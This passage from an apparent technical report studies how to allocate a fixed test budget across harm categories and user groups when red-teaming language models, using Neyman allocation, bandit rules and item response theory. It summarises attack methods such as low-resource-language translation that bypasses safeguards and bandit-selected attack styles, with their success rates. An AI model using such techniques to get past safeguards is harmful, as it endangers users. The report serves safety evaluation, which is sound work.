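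Equal allocation is a weak baseline in the simulated experiment because the largest group is fifty times the size of the smallest. Allocating tests in proportion to group size, without any adaptation, would score about 1.14 by the variance formula. Most of the experiment's improvement over equal allocation comes from knowing the group sizes, not from learning the variances.

Morikawa and colleagues warn that a rule optimised for one average can give very little of the budget to groups with low variance or low weight, even if those groups matter for fairness or safety. In their simulated problem, the group with the 35 percent error rate makes up 1 percent of the population, so the ideal allocation gives it about 47 of 2,000 tests, although it would be the most important group for an evaluator looking for weaknesses. They recommend minimum quotas for every group.

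One can also estimate the missing standard deviations with a cheaper model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. They run a smaller model ten times on every question in a pool and sort the questions into five groups by how much the meaning of its answers varies. They then use the agreement among those answers to estimate how variable the target model's score will be in each group. Experts grade the target model on a random sample from each group. The resulting estimate of the target model's overall score is unbiased even if the smaller model is a poor guide, because the smaller model's answers affect only the groups and their sample sizes.

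With 70 graded answers, the mean squared error was up to 28 percent lower than with simple random sampling. At equal precision, the method needed 15 to 28 percent fewer labels on four benchmarks, or 22.9 percent fewer on average. In one comparison, its error was 83.7 percent of the error from random sampling, and it would have been 82.8 percent if the standard deviations had been known exactly. But the allocation is cautious, because Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to each estimated standard deviation. Since the estimates can be at most 0.5, no group gets more than 1.7 times as many tests per question as another.

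All four benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning or perception, and their answers are easy to check automatically. Harmful responses are open-ended, and a small model's uncertainty about an exam question may be a poor predictor of whether a larger model will refuse to help with fraud. The method could still be useful in red-teaming if a cheaper model from the same family fails on similar prompts, but an evaluator would have to check this first.

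The possible gain also depends on how much the standard deviations differ. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) divided repeated runs among a benchmark's tasks, many of which a model almost always passes or almost always fails. A short pilot run followed by approximate Neyman allocation lowered the variance by 12.8 percent on average with 8 runs per task, and by 33.6 percent with 64. Knowing the standard deviations exactly would have lowered it by about 60 percent. In the six-category example with equal weights, that knowledge saves only 13 percent, which leaves little reason to adapt.

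### When a shortlist or a near-tie is good enough

A developer with time to fix two categories needs to know the two weakest, but not their order, so the evaluation mainly has to distinguish B, at 9 percent, from C, at 5. This is easier than finding the single weakest category, because equal allocation puts B and C in the wrong order in only about 0.7 percent of evaluations, compared with 6 percent for A and B. Finding the three weakest would be harder than finding two, because C and D are only 2 points apart and equal allocation would swap them about 5 percent of the time.

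UGapE can find any number of the weakest categories. APT can too if the evaluator sets a limit midway between the rates of the last category included and the first one left out, but in practice the evaluator rarely knows where that is. For the two weakest, the limit is 7 percent, and APT would give B and C about 37 percent of the tests each.

Accepting near-ties saves even more tests. If any category within 3 points of the highest rate will do, both A and B are right answers. With equal allocation and only 100 tests per category, an evaluator would name one of the other four at most about 5 percent of the time. That takes 600 tests instead of 3,000, and the risk is roughly the same as the risk of naming B instead of A with all 3,000. An evaluator should therefore decide what difference between categories would change the developer's plans before running more tests to detect a smaller one.

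### When some failures are worse than others

Red-team results usually count all harmful responses equally. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 report the proportion of successful attacks, while only 21 report any score for how harmful the responses are.

*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) weights a harmful response 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. Its full score also gives credit for safe alternatives, penalises disagreement among the three language models grading the responses, and reduces the penalty if a response includes a legal or ethical disclaimer.

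The weights alone can change which category is the weakest. Suppose all of C's failures are high severity and all failures in the other five categories are low severity. C's weighted rate is then 5 percent, A's is 4 and B's is 3, so C replaces A as the weakest category. This happens whenever a failure in C counts more than 2.4 times as much as one in A.

The tests then have to separate C from A, and B matters much less. This is harder than the original task because C and A are only 1 point apart on the weighted scale. Reducing the risk of putting them in the wrong order to 1 percent takes about 3,200 tests in each, compared with 1,130 for A and B without weights. With 500 tests in each, A would appear worse than C about 18 percent of the time. C's weighted results also vary twice as much as A's, so C should get about two thirds of the tests that go to the pair. A rule that treats all results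 as equally variable would give C too few.

When the aim is a safety limit, weighting a category by severity amounts to giving more serious categories a stricter limit. If failures in C count three times as much as others, a general limit of 4 percent becomes 1.3 percent for C. APT can use a separate limit for each category without any other change.

When a grader scores severity on a scale, the evaluator also has to choose the score at which a response counts as harmful. Wan and colleagues had a language model score responses to attacks from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave a rate of 4.6 percent, while counting only 5s gave 1.3 percent. The same responses would therefore exceed a 4 percent limit under the first cutoff but not the second.

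## Can the same rules find the user groups a model serves worst?

A user group is a set of people who share a language, dialect, age range, disability or other trait that might affect how well a model treats them. A group's rate is the probability that one test representing that group ends in a harmful response. The same rules can search for the group with the highest rate, because the mathematics stays the same when the arms are user groups instead of harm categories. The practical difficulties are that the evaluator must decide who or what stands in for each group, and that crossing groups with harm categories soon produces more combinations than the test budget can cover.

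### What stands in for a user group

Language is the easiest trait to test, because the evaluator can translate the prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government AI institutes. The institutes tested two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages and five harm categories, with 100 to 251 prompts per category. On average, human reviewers found 85.1 percent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's.

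English was generally a little ahead, but on privacy it scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Some of this gap may be due to chance. With 148 privacy prompts per language, the difference between two languages has a standard error of 4 or 5 points, and picking the best of nine languages tends to exaggerate the gap.

Smaller tests can show that a gap exists without showing who is worst off. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), translating unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data raised the rate at which they got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1 percent to 79 percent in a 2023 experiment. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave 35 unsafe responses to 375 prompts in five other languages and none to 75 prompts in English. If language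 made no difference, the chance that none of the 35 would be to English prompts is about 0.1 percent. But with 75 prompts per language, the difference between any two of the other languages has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points, so the test cannot rank them.

For groups that share a language, the evaluator can use a persona, a written description of an imaginary user. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) varies the persona's ethnicity and religion. The evaluator can also show the persona only to the grader. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for health and financial advice without saying who was asking. A language model then graded each response with and without a persona. Responses that scored about 5 out of 7 for safety without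 a persona scored about 3 when the grader knew that the user was highly vulnerable. A gap remained even when the prompt included up to five facts about the user.

Testing by user group differs from testing by harm category because the same response can be safe for one group and unsafe for another. The size of the drop is uncertain, since Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the grader against human experts on a large scale.

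Simulated users may also behave unlike real ones. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people and language models ask the same customer-service agent for help with retail orders. The agent completed 50.6 percent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent. Results with simulated users differed from those with real users by an average of 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 points for AAVE speakers. The study measured task success, not safety, and its simulated users had no assigned dialect or age, so simulated users with detailed personas might match real ones more closely.

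Real members of a group can be hard to find. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most groups but only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 and over, with four tasks each. An adaptive rule cannot send a group more tests than its members can supply. With only 88 tests of a group with a harmful-response rate of 12 percent, the standard error would be 3.5 points. Even if the evaluator knew that another group's rate was exactly 9 percent, they would rank the two groups in the wrong order about 19 percent of the time.

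### Choosing data for the worst-off group during training

The closest worked-out method for user groups comes from research on fairness, and it chooses training data instead of tests. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, train one classifier for several groups and try to make the highest group error as low as possible, a goal known as minimax fairness. In each round t, their algorithm works as follows:

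1. If any group has had fewer than t^ξ rounds, choose the group with the fewest. The setting ξ lies between 0 and 1, and this step is called forced exploration.
2. Otherwise, choose the group with the highest optimistic index.
3. Draw two labelled examples from that group. Add one to the shared training set and keep the other for measuring the group's error.
4. Retrain the classifier.

The index for group z is

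observed loss + e_z + (2C/π_z) × Σ π_j e_j,

where the loss measures the current classifier's errors on the group's held-out examples, e_z is an allowance for chance that shrinks as the group gets more examples, π_z is the group's share of the training set, and C is a constant. The sum runs over all groups j. The last term is needed because a classifier trained on a finite sample differs from the ideal one for the same mix of groups, and the difference can be largest for groups with a small share. For large models, Shekhar and colleagues replace both allowances with a constant divided by √n, where n is the group's number of examples. That is almost the same form as the UCB-E score.

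The guarantee assumes that giving a group a larger share of the mix always lowers its loss, and that each group's best classifier does better on that group than on any other. Under these assumptions, exactly one mix gives all groups the same loss, and that mix also has the lowest worst-group loss. With a large enough budget N, the worst group's loss exceeds this minimum by an amount that shrinks like 1/√N, ignoring logarithms. Shekhar and colleagues also proved that no rule can improve on that rate in general.

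Forced exploration prevents an unlucky start from determining the result. In the simulations, a greedy rule that always chose the group with the highest observed loss often got stuck on the wrong mix of groups, while the optimistic rule found the right one. But on census data, all the methods approached the same worst-group accuracy, 80.5 percent, because the type of classifier they used could do no better for white men. The adaptive rules were ahead only while the samples were small.

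Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, use a simpler rule. At each step, they measure every group's loss on that group's fixed comparison set, draw a fresh example from the group with the highest loss, and use it to adjust the model slightly. The rule needs no forced exploration because it measures all the groups at every step. If the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minimum), the excess loss from training shrinks like 1/√T over T steps. The comparison sets add an error that depends on the size of the smallest set and doesn't shrink with more steps.

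Both methods change the model while they sample, whereas an audit keeps the model fixed. In training, examples from the worst-off group should improve the model for that group until another group becomes the worst off, and the rule then switches to that one. In an audit, further tests of a group do not change its failure rate. An auditor who always tests the group with the highest observed rate is therefore only searching for failures, and learns too little about the other groups. The optimistic index and forced exploration can still be used in an audit, but the guarantee does not carry over.

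### Sixty cells and three aims

Six harm categories and ten user groups make 60 combinations, or cells, so with T = 3,000, equal allocation gives each cell 50 tests. Abernethy and colleagues handle overlapping groups by treating every intersection as a separate group. If the evaluator splits each of the ten groups into three age ranges, and each of those into people with and without a disability, there are 360 cells with about eight tests each.

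Suppose each category has the same average rate as before, but one of the ten groups fares worse than the other nine. The last two columns are about the search for that group within its category.

| Category | Rate in nine groups | Rate in the worst-served group | Chance of naming the wrong group with 50 tests per cell | Tests per cell for a risk of at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.5% | 16.5% | 64% | about 620 |
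| B | 7% | 27% | 2% | about 40 |
| C | 4.5% | 9.5% | 50% | about 330 |
| D | 2% | 12% | 9% | about 80 |
| E | 1% | 11% | 5% | about 70 |
| F | 0.5% | 5.5% | 20% | about 150 |

A is still the weakest category on average, but the model's worst failure is in B, for one group.

**Finding the single worst cell** is the original problem with 60 arms instead of six. Equal allocation misses the 27 percent cell about 18 percent of the time, because each cell gets only 50 tests and another cell can easily look worse by chance. Successive Rejects would give the two finalists about 350 tests each and, by a rough calculation, miss the worst cell only about 2 percent of the time.

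Faster rules are riskier with so many cells. Sequential Halving would drop 30 of them after eight tests each. The worst cell has an 8 percent chance of showing no harmful response by then, and most cells with no harmful responses are dropped, so the rule would drop the worst cell in the first round about 6 percent of the time. Forced exploration with ξ = ½ would be too slow. It requires √t tests in every cell by test t, which is impossible with 60 cells before test 3,600, so a 3,000-test audit would split its tests equally.

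Gabillon and colleagues designed GapE for the task of finding the worst-served group in each category. If UCB-E were run over all 60 cells, it would concentrate on the cells with the highest rates overall and could neglect the search within F. GapE compares each cell only with others in its category.

This task is much harder than finding the worst cell. Equal allocation gets all six groups right only about 12 percent of the time. An evaluator who knew the rates could keep the risk of error in each category to 5 percent with about 13,000 tests. Equal allocation would need about 37,000, because it would have to give every cell as many tests as the cells in category A need.

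*Semi-overlapping Multi-bandit Best Arm Identification for Sequential Support Network Learning* (Antos, Millinghoffer and Antal, 2025) tightens GapE's error bound. In this example, the number of tests that guarantees at most a 5 percent chance of error falls from about 52 million to 21 million, which is still too many to be useful in planning. *Multiple Identifications in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2012) offers an elimination rule for the same problem. Unlike GapE, this rule has no parameter to tune.

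*Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) found that GapE used many pulls on near-ties, where the choice hardly affects the outcome. In the example, dividing the tests in proportion to 1/Δ² would put 84 percent of them in A, C and F, where naming the wrong group results in a 5-point error. B would get less than 2 percent, or about five tests per group, although the error there would be 20 points. With so few tests, the worst-served group in B would have a 21 percent chance of showing no harmful response.

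An evaluator can also look for the weakest category for each user group. *Active Context Selection Improves Simple Regret in Contextual Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2026) shows that when mistakes are weighted by group size, allocating tests in proportion to each group's population share to the power 2/3 is optimal in the worst case, up to a constant factor. A group one eighth as large as another should therefore get a quarter as many tests, rather than an eighth as many.

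**The category whose worst group is worst off** is the one that contains the worst cell, here category B. The evaluator doesn't have to find the worst-served group in every category first. Doing so would take about 6,200 tests on A's ten similar groups, although all of them are far below 27 percent. *Max-Min Grouped Bandits* (Wang and Scarlett, 2021) gives a similar example of this waste.

The paper addresses a slightly different problem, which is to find the set of arms whose lowest average is highest. Its elimination rule stops testing an arm once that arm cannot be the lowest in any set that could still win. If each set is a harm category and the averages are harmful-response rates, the answer is A, where even the best-protected groups get harmful responses 11.5 percent of the time. If the averages are safe-response rates, the answer is F, whose worst-served group is better protected than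 the worst-served group in any other category. An evaluator therefore has to say which question "worst" refers to.

In *Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits*, Mukherjee and Moharir (2026) combine Successive Rejects with APT in a related rule for finding the option with the best average among those that exceed a minimum in every segment. A developer could use it to pick the safest model on average from those whose rate of safe responses exceeds a set minimum for each of the ten user groups.

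### What sharing results between cells assumes

The simplest way to share results between cells is to average over categories, which raises the number of tests per user group from 50 to 300. If the same group is worst served in all six categories, its average rate is 13.6 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for the others, and equal allocation will almost never miss it. But if a different group is worst served in each category, the highest average is only 7.8 percent, and averaging hides five of the six problems.

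A more flexible approach assumes that each cell's rate depends in a simple way on known features. LinGapE, a gap-based rule from *Fully adaptive algorithm for pure exploration in linear bandits* (2017), assumes that every arm's average is a weighted sum of its features. If the features are category and user group, 15 numbers describe all 60 cells, and every test in Kiswahili improves the estimates for all the Kiswahili cells.

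The fitted model assumes that a group is worse off by the same number of points in every category. That assumption fails in the example, even if the same group is always the worst served. With equal numbers of tests in every cell, the fitted rates for that group would approach 20.3 percent in A and 17.3 percent in B, while the true rates are 16.5 percent and 27 percent. The evaluator would name the wrong cell, and running more tests would make that mistake more certain.

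Vij and colleagues' results suggest real rates don't follow such a simple pattern. English usually did best, but not on privacy. Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili did particularly badly under jailbreaks, with about 50 percent acceptable responses from at least one of the models. The two models also differed by up to 31 points in Kiswahili, so results from one model are a poor guide to another.

Sometimes the evaluator can use the same tests for several groups without assuming anything about the rates. Antos and colleagues study problems in which one pull gives a separate result for each of several searches. Grading with personas works this way, because the evaluator can grade one response to a fraud prompt separately for each of ten user profiles. When looking for each group's weakest category, 3,000 responses would then give 500 results per cell instead of 50, but would require 30,000 grades.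 This works only if the model receives the same prompt whoever the user is, so it cannot replace separate tests in each language.

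## What has adaptive allocation achieved in tests of language models?

No published study appears to have used a fixed-budget best-arm rule to find a language model's weakest harm category. Tests of adaptive allocation on language models for related aims have found savings from nothing to more than 99 percent, and much depends on what is treated as an arm. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats each prompt as an arm, and *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) treats each attack style as one. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) selects prompts from a benchmark using earlier models' results on them. Only *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) chooses among risk categories.

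| Study | Arm | Aim | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kher and colleagues | One prompt | Count the prompts above a set pass rate | Testing every prompt in turn |
| Ziakas and colleagues | One of 10 attack styles | Successful attacks | Other attack methods, random choice of style |
| Zhang and colleagues | One of 12 risk categories | As many failures as possible | Replaying fixed prompts |
| Spagliardi and colleagues | One benchmark prompt | Rank models by overall safety | Random prompts |

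### Prompts as arms

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so each prompt has its own pass rate. Kher and colleagues want to know how many prompts in a benchmark have a pass rate above a limit, such as 90 percent. This is the thresholding problem again, with prompts in place of harm categories. Their rule keeps a posterior for each prompt's pass rate and repeats three steps:

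1. For each prompt, compute γ, the probability that its pass rate is below the limit. The prompt adds γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the count.
2. Work out how much one more response would lower that variance on average.
3. Test the prompt with the largest reduction.

In step 2, the greedy version estimates the pass rate with the posterior mean, and the Thompson version uses a random draw from the posterior. "Greedy" here means that the rule selects tests for the information they provide, rather than to find as many failures as possible.

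Greedy allocation needed 43 to 44 percent fewer responses than testing every prompt in turn on two benchmarks for AI agents, GAIA (27 web-research questions) and ALFWorld (15 simulated household tasks). On GAIA, the average error in the count fell to half a question after 8 responses per question instead of 14. On MT-Bench, where a pass means that one model's answer beats another's, greedy allocation needed over 50 percent fewer responses.

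These savings measure how fast the rule approaches the posterior it would have after seeing every stored response. That posterior is a reasonable target for someone deciding when to stop testing, but it can differ from the true answer. With ten responses per question on GAIA, testing in turn had 3.4 times the error of greedy allocation by this measure. When Kher and colleagues compared both methods with a plain count of the questions whose observed pass rate was above the limit, the ratio was 1.11. On ALFWorld, the same change lowered the ratio from 3.01 to 1.02. Part of the reason is that the plain count is itself noisy, because it uses only 20 stored responses per question.

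The fourth benchmark, JailbreakBench, is the closest to red-teaming. It has 100 harmful prompts, and the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, passes when it refuses. With a limit of 95 percent, greedy allocation saved nothing.

The distances to the limit explain most of this. In the stored responses, the model refused 95 of the 100 prompts more than 95 percent of the time. Their refusal rates are at most 5 points above the limit, so it takes many responses to confirm that they exceed it. With the prior that Kher and colleagues used, the model has to refuse a prompt 38 times in a row before the probability that its rate exceeds the limit reaches 95 percent. For 95 prompts, that takes about 3,600 responses out of a budget of 5,000. The variances are also nearly the same, because a prompt that the model almost always refuses has a variance close to zero. With such similar distances and variances, the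 ideal shares are almost equal, and an adaptive rule gains almost nothing by moving tests between prompts.

With a limit of 80 percent, nine refusals in a row are enough. The rule can settle the 95 easy prompts with about 860 responses and spend the rest on the few prompts in doubt. At limits of 80 percent or lower, greedy allocation saved 54 to 84 percent on the same benchmark. (At 90 percent, it never reached and held the accuracy that testing in turn had at the full budget.)

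An evaluator should expect the same with harm categories if a model fails about equally rarely in all of them. But Kher and colleagues used the adaptive rule only for the count, so their study doesn't test it as a way to find the worst arm. They estimated the refusal rate of the worst prompt from equal numbers of responses to each prompt, and found a 90 percent probability that the model refuses some JailbreakBench prompt less than 2 percent of the time.

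### Rules that hunt for failures

Ziakas and colleagues trained ten attackers, each a small add-on that makes the same language model write prompts in one style. During an attack, a bandit rule picks the style of the next prompt, and a safety classifier labels the response as harmful or not. They tried two bandit rules. ε-greedy picks the style with the highest success rate so far in 90 percent of attempts and a random style in the rest. UCB adds an allowance for uncertainty to each style's success rate and picks the style with the highest total. The allowance is √2 × √(ln t/n), where t is the number of attempts so far and n is the number in that style.

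With ten attempts per request, UCB succeeded at least once on 93.3 percent of the requests to GPT-4o, compared with 82.4 percent for the best earlier method. With one attempt, it succeeded on 29.8 percent, compared with 48.2 percent for the earlier method. These figures compare complete attack systems, so they don't show how much the allocation contributed. A smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 8B measured that contribution, using ε-greedy as the bandit rule and one attempt per request.

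| Attackers | Random style (% successful) | Style chosen by the bandit rule (% successful) |
|---|---|---|
| Without special training | 38.5 | 50.9 |
| Trained for each style | 55.8 | 58.7 |

The test set had 104 requests, so the difference in the second row is three requests. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 7 points. The 12-point gain in the first row is more convincing, though still less than two standard errors.

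The measured success rate also depends on how successes are counted. This experiment counted a response as a success if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that sending unchanged requests several times gave an apparent success rate of 100 percent under such a check, but only 50 percent when a language model graded the answers. Ziakas and colleagues also ran a second benchmark graded by a trained classifier, and UCB still succeeded on 70.5 to 95 percent of requests, with 20 attempts per request.

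The paper suggests that the style a rule used most is the one the model is most vulnerable to. Its data make this doubtful, because the two rules, ε-greedy and UCB, agreed on the most-used style for only one of four models. For GPT-4o, ε-greedy made 45.8 percent of its attempts in a style that received 7.3 percent of UCB's attempts, one of UCB's lowest shares for that model.

Rules that collect successes can be expected to disagree in this way. Under ε-greedy, a style that never takes the lead gets only random attempts, about 1 percent of the total. With 104 requests and ten attempts each, that is at most about ten attempts, which gives a success rate near 50 percent a standard error of 16 points. The best style can therefore be passed over if its first few attempts go badly. UCB spreads its attempts more evenly because its allowance for uncertainty is large. After 1,000 attempts, a style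 that has had 100 of them still has an allowance of 37 points. But the style UCB tries most is not always the best either, and neither rule keeps testing the top two until their order is clear.

CART, a system built by Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research, comes closest to addressing the problem of harm categories. One model writes the tests and another grades the results. CART tests each of 12 risk categories once, then uses ordinary Thompson sampling to choose the category for most later tests. The categories include jailbreaks and the misuse of specialist knowledge, but also faults that this report doesn't count as harms, such as refusing harmless requests.

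Zhang and colleagues ran CART on seven models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with 1,000 or 3,200 tests per run. CART found failures at a higher rate than replaying stored prompts for every model that had a baseline. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing categories, because CART also rewrites prompts based on earlier failures. The rewriting probably matters more. With Kimi K2.6 as the tested model, the average failure rate ranged from 12.7 to 57.8 percent depending on which model wrote the tests. A run with the same test writer and equal numbers of tests per category would separate the two effects, but the study didn't include one.

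CART also shows why the number of tests each category receives is a poor guide to which is weakest. In one set of runs, most tests went to two categories, overconfident answers and errors that build on earlier errors, but the highest failure rate was in a third, claims about the model's own identity. In a shorter run of 99 tests, the first 12 found no failures, and 58 of the remaining 87 went to two categories. The other ten categories received about four tests each over the whole run. A category with a failure rate of 12 percent has a 60 percent chance of showing no failures in four tests.

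### Savings that come from earlier models

The largest reported saving comes from a different idea. Spagliardi and colleagues use item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model one number for its safety, θ, and each prompt two numbers, its difficulty b and its discrimination a. The probability that the model responds safely is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Discrimination (a) measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The information a prompt gives about θ is a² × P(1 − P). This is greatest when the model has an even chance of responding safely, and doubling the discrimination quadruples it at the same P. The procedure estimates a and b from the results of earlier models. It then gives a new model the most informative prompt at its current θ, updates θ and repeats.

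On AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark with 5,694 prompts, six adaptively chosen prompts per model ranked ten new models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 means the same order, with 99.9 percent fewer prompts. But 38 random prompts gave a correlation of 0.93, with 99.3 percent fewer. Most of the reduction is therefore possible because the benchmark has far more prompts than a ranking needs, and adaptive selection adds only the last part. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, random prompts did as well as chosen ones. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random questions did better. About 560 of them gave a correlation of 0.90, while the adaptive method had reached only 0.82 after 3,000.

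The method can't find a model's own weakest category, because it describes each model by a single number, θ. Two models with the same θ get the same predicted rate in every category, even if one of them is unusually weak on fraud. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait.

An experiment on ordinary abilities in *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) suggests how much this matters. *FailureScope* grouped 1,253 tasks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge into 25 clusters, according to which of 18 models failed on them. For each model, it rebuilt the clusters without that model and measured how well a small sample of tasks recovered the ranking of its weaknesses. The table shows Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the right order and about 0 for a random one.

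| How tasks were chosen | 25 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Item response theory | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Spread over the clusters | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

With 25 tasks, choosing the items most informative about overall ability revealed nothing about the order of the weaknesses, because this method doesn't take the clusters into account. With 50 tasks, the best method was to spread them over the clusters without adapting to the model's results. By 500 tasks, item response theory did better than spreading. For harm categories, this supports giving every category some tests before using any rule that concentrates tests on particular categories.

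### A replay test for harm categories

Two papers apply best-arm identification to language models, but neither uses harm categories as the arms. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) treats whole models as arms and divides a fixed budget among them to rank them. In *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the arms are the labels that a screening model could give to one message, and the system calls the model repeatedly until one label is clearly the most frequent. The Neyman studies aimed to estimate averages rather than find the weakest category.

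In the six-category example, equal allocation errs in 6 percent of evaluations and the H1-balanced schedule in 1.3 percent. A live experiment would need about 250 complete evaluations with each rule, or 1.5 million tests, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

Researchers can test allocation rules at almost no expense by replaying stored results. For JailbreakBench, Kher and colleagues stored about 10,400 graded responses and drew on them for 1,000 runs of each of three rules, which would have taken 15 million live responses. For harm categories, the results that Spagliardi and colleagues used would be a good start, since they cover 82 models on AIR-Bench. The benchmark's 314 narrow categories have only about 18 prompts each, so a researcher would have to merge them. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated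 Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) lists 18 broader categories, including fraud and privacy violations. If the prompts were divided equally among them, each category would have 316.

The replay could work as follows:

1. For one model, treat the share of harmful verdicts in each category as its true rate, and compute H1.
2. Shuffle the verdicts in each category into a list.
3. Run every rule on the same lists with the same budget. When a rule tests a category, uncover the next verdict on that category's list.
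4. Record whether the rule named the right category and, if it didn't, the simple regret.
5. Repeat with several thousand new shuffles, then go on to the next model.

A comparison of allocation rules should include equal allocation, Successive Rejects, the H1-balanced schedule, UGapE and top-two Thompson sampling. Adding ordinary Thompson sampling, which tries to find as many failures as possible, would show how much that goal reduces accuracy in identifying the weakest category.

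The lists are short, which can make the adaptive rules look more accurate than they are. Once a rule has uncovered 250 of 316 verdicts, the standard error of its estimate is less than half of what it would be with 250 fresh prompts, because few verdicts are left that could change the result. With 18 categories and 3,000 tests, Successive Rejects would need 498 verdicts for each finalist, more than such a list contains. The researcher can avoid these problems by returning each verdict to its list after use, so that it can be drawn again. The replay is then effectively a simulation that uses real models' rates instead of invented ones.

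That would still be worth having, because H1 for 82 models would show how often useful, moderate gaps occur in practice. The stored rates would make the task look somewhat too easy, since chance spreads observed rates further apart than the true ones. With 316 prompts per category, two categories with true rates of 12 and 9 percent would also appear in the wrong order about 11 percent of the time. CART's records would be unsuitable for a replay, because each prompt depends on earlier results.

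Another competitor is to guess, without running any tests, the category that was weakest in most earlier models. If nearly every model fails most often on sexual content, this guess will be hard to beat. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, gives some reason to expect the guess to fail often, because its ranking of models changes from one risk category to another. Changes in safeguards can also make old results misleading, as *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) found for the success rates of known attacks. The replay would show how many tests an adaptive rule needs before it outperforms the guess.

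## Does a harm category have one stable rate that independent tests can measure?

Replaying stored verdicts keeps every category's rate fixed and makes each draw independent of the last, but live red-teaming does not guarantee either condition. Many prompts are variations on one idea, testers get better with practice or run out of easy targets, and developers update the model during testing. Some of these problems only require more tests, while others can make an allocation rule permanently drop the weakest category.

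### Prompts that share a template

Evaluators often write a few templates and fill in the details to produce many prompts, so results from the same template are correlated.

Suppose the tests in a category come in clusters of m prompts, one cluster per template. One test has variance σ², and two tests from the same template have a correlation of ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines this intra-cluster correlation as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. The number of harmful responses in a cluster then has a variance made up of m single-test terms and m(m − 1) terms for pairs:

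mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the m tests were independent, the variance of their sum would be mσ². Correlation between the tests multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, a factor called the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would be equally informative.

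With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. In category A, this correlation means the templates' own rates vary around 12 percent with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The 768 tests that Successive Rejects runs in each finalist then give as much information as 404 independent tests. The gap between A and B shrinks from 1.92 standard errors to 1.39, and the chance of naming B rises from 2.7 to about 8 percent. Under equal allocation, that chance rises from 6 to 13 percent. Either rule would need 1.9 times as many tests to restore its original error rate.

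That calculation assumes that the evaluator writes new templates as testing continues. If each category has a fixed set of templates, an adaptive rule keeps drawing prompts from the same templates in the leading categories, so m grows. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that repeated results from one item provide no more information than 1/ρ independent results. With 50 templates and ρ = 0.1, a category's effective sample size therefore cannot exceed 500.

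| Tests in each of A and B | Chance of naming B, independent tests | Chance of naming B, 50 templates per category |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (equal allocation) | 6% | 13% |
| 768 (Successive Rejects) | 2.7% | 11% |
| 1,042 (H1-balanced schedule) | 1.3% | 10% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6% |

Most of the benefit of adaptive allocation disappears. An evaluator who plans to concentrate tests on the finalist categories therefore needs new templates for them, and should pick a template at random before picking a prompt from it. If creating a template takes as much effort as running C tests, the most efficient number of prompts per template is √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ), which is six for C = 4 and ρ = 0.1.

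The ceiling applies only if the evaluator wants the rate over all the templates testers might have written. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes this "generalized" performance from performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions. For the fixed set, differences between templates cause no error as long as every template gets its share of the tests. But a developer usually cares about generalized performance, because real users won't stick to the evaluator's 50 templates.

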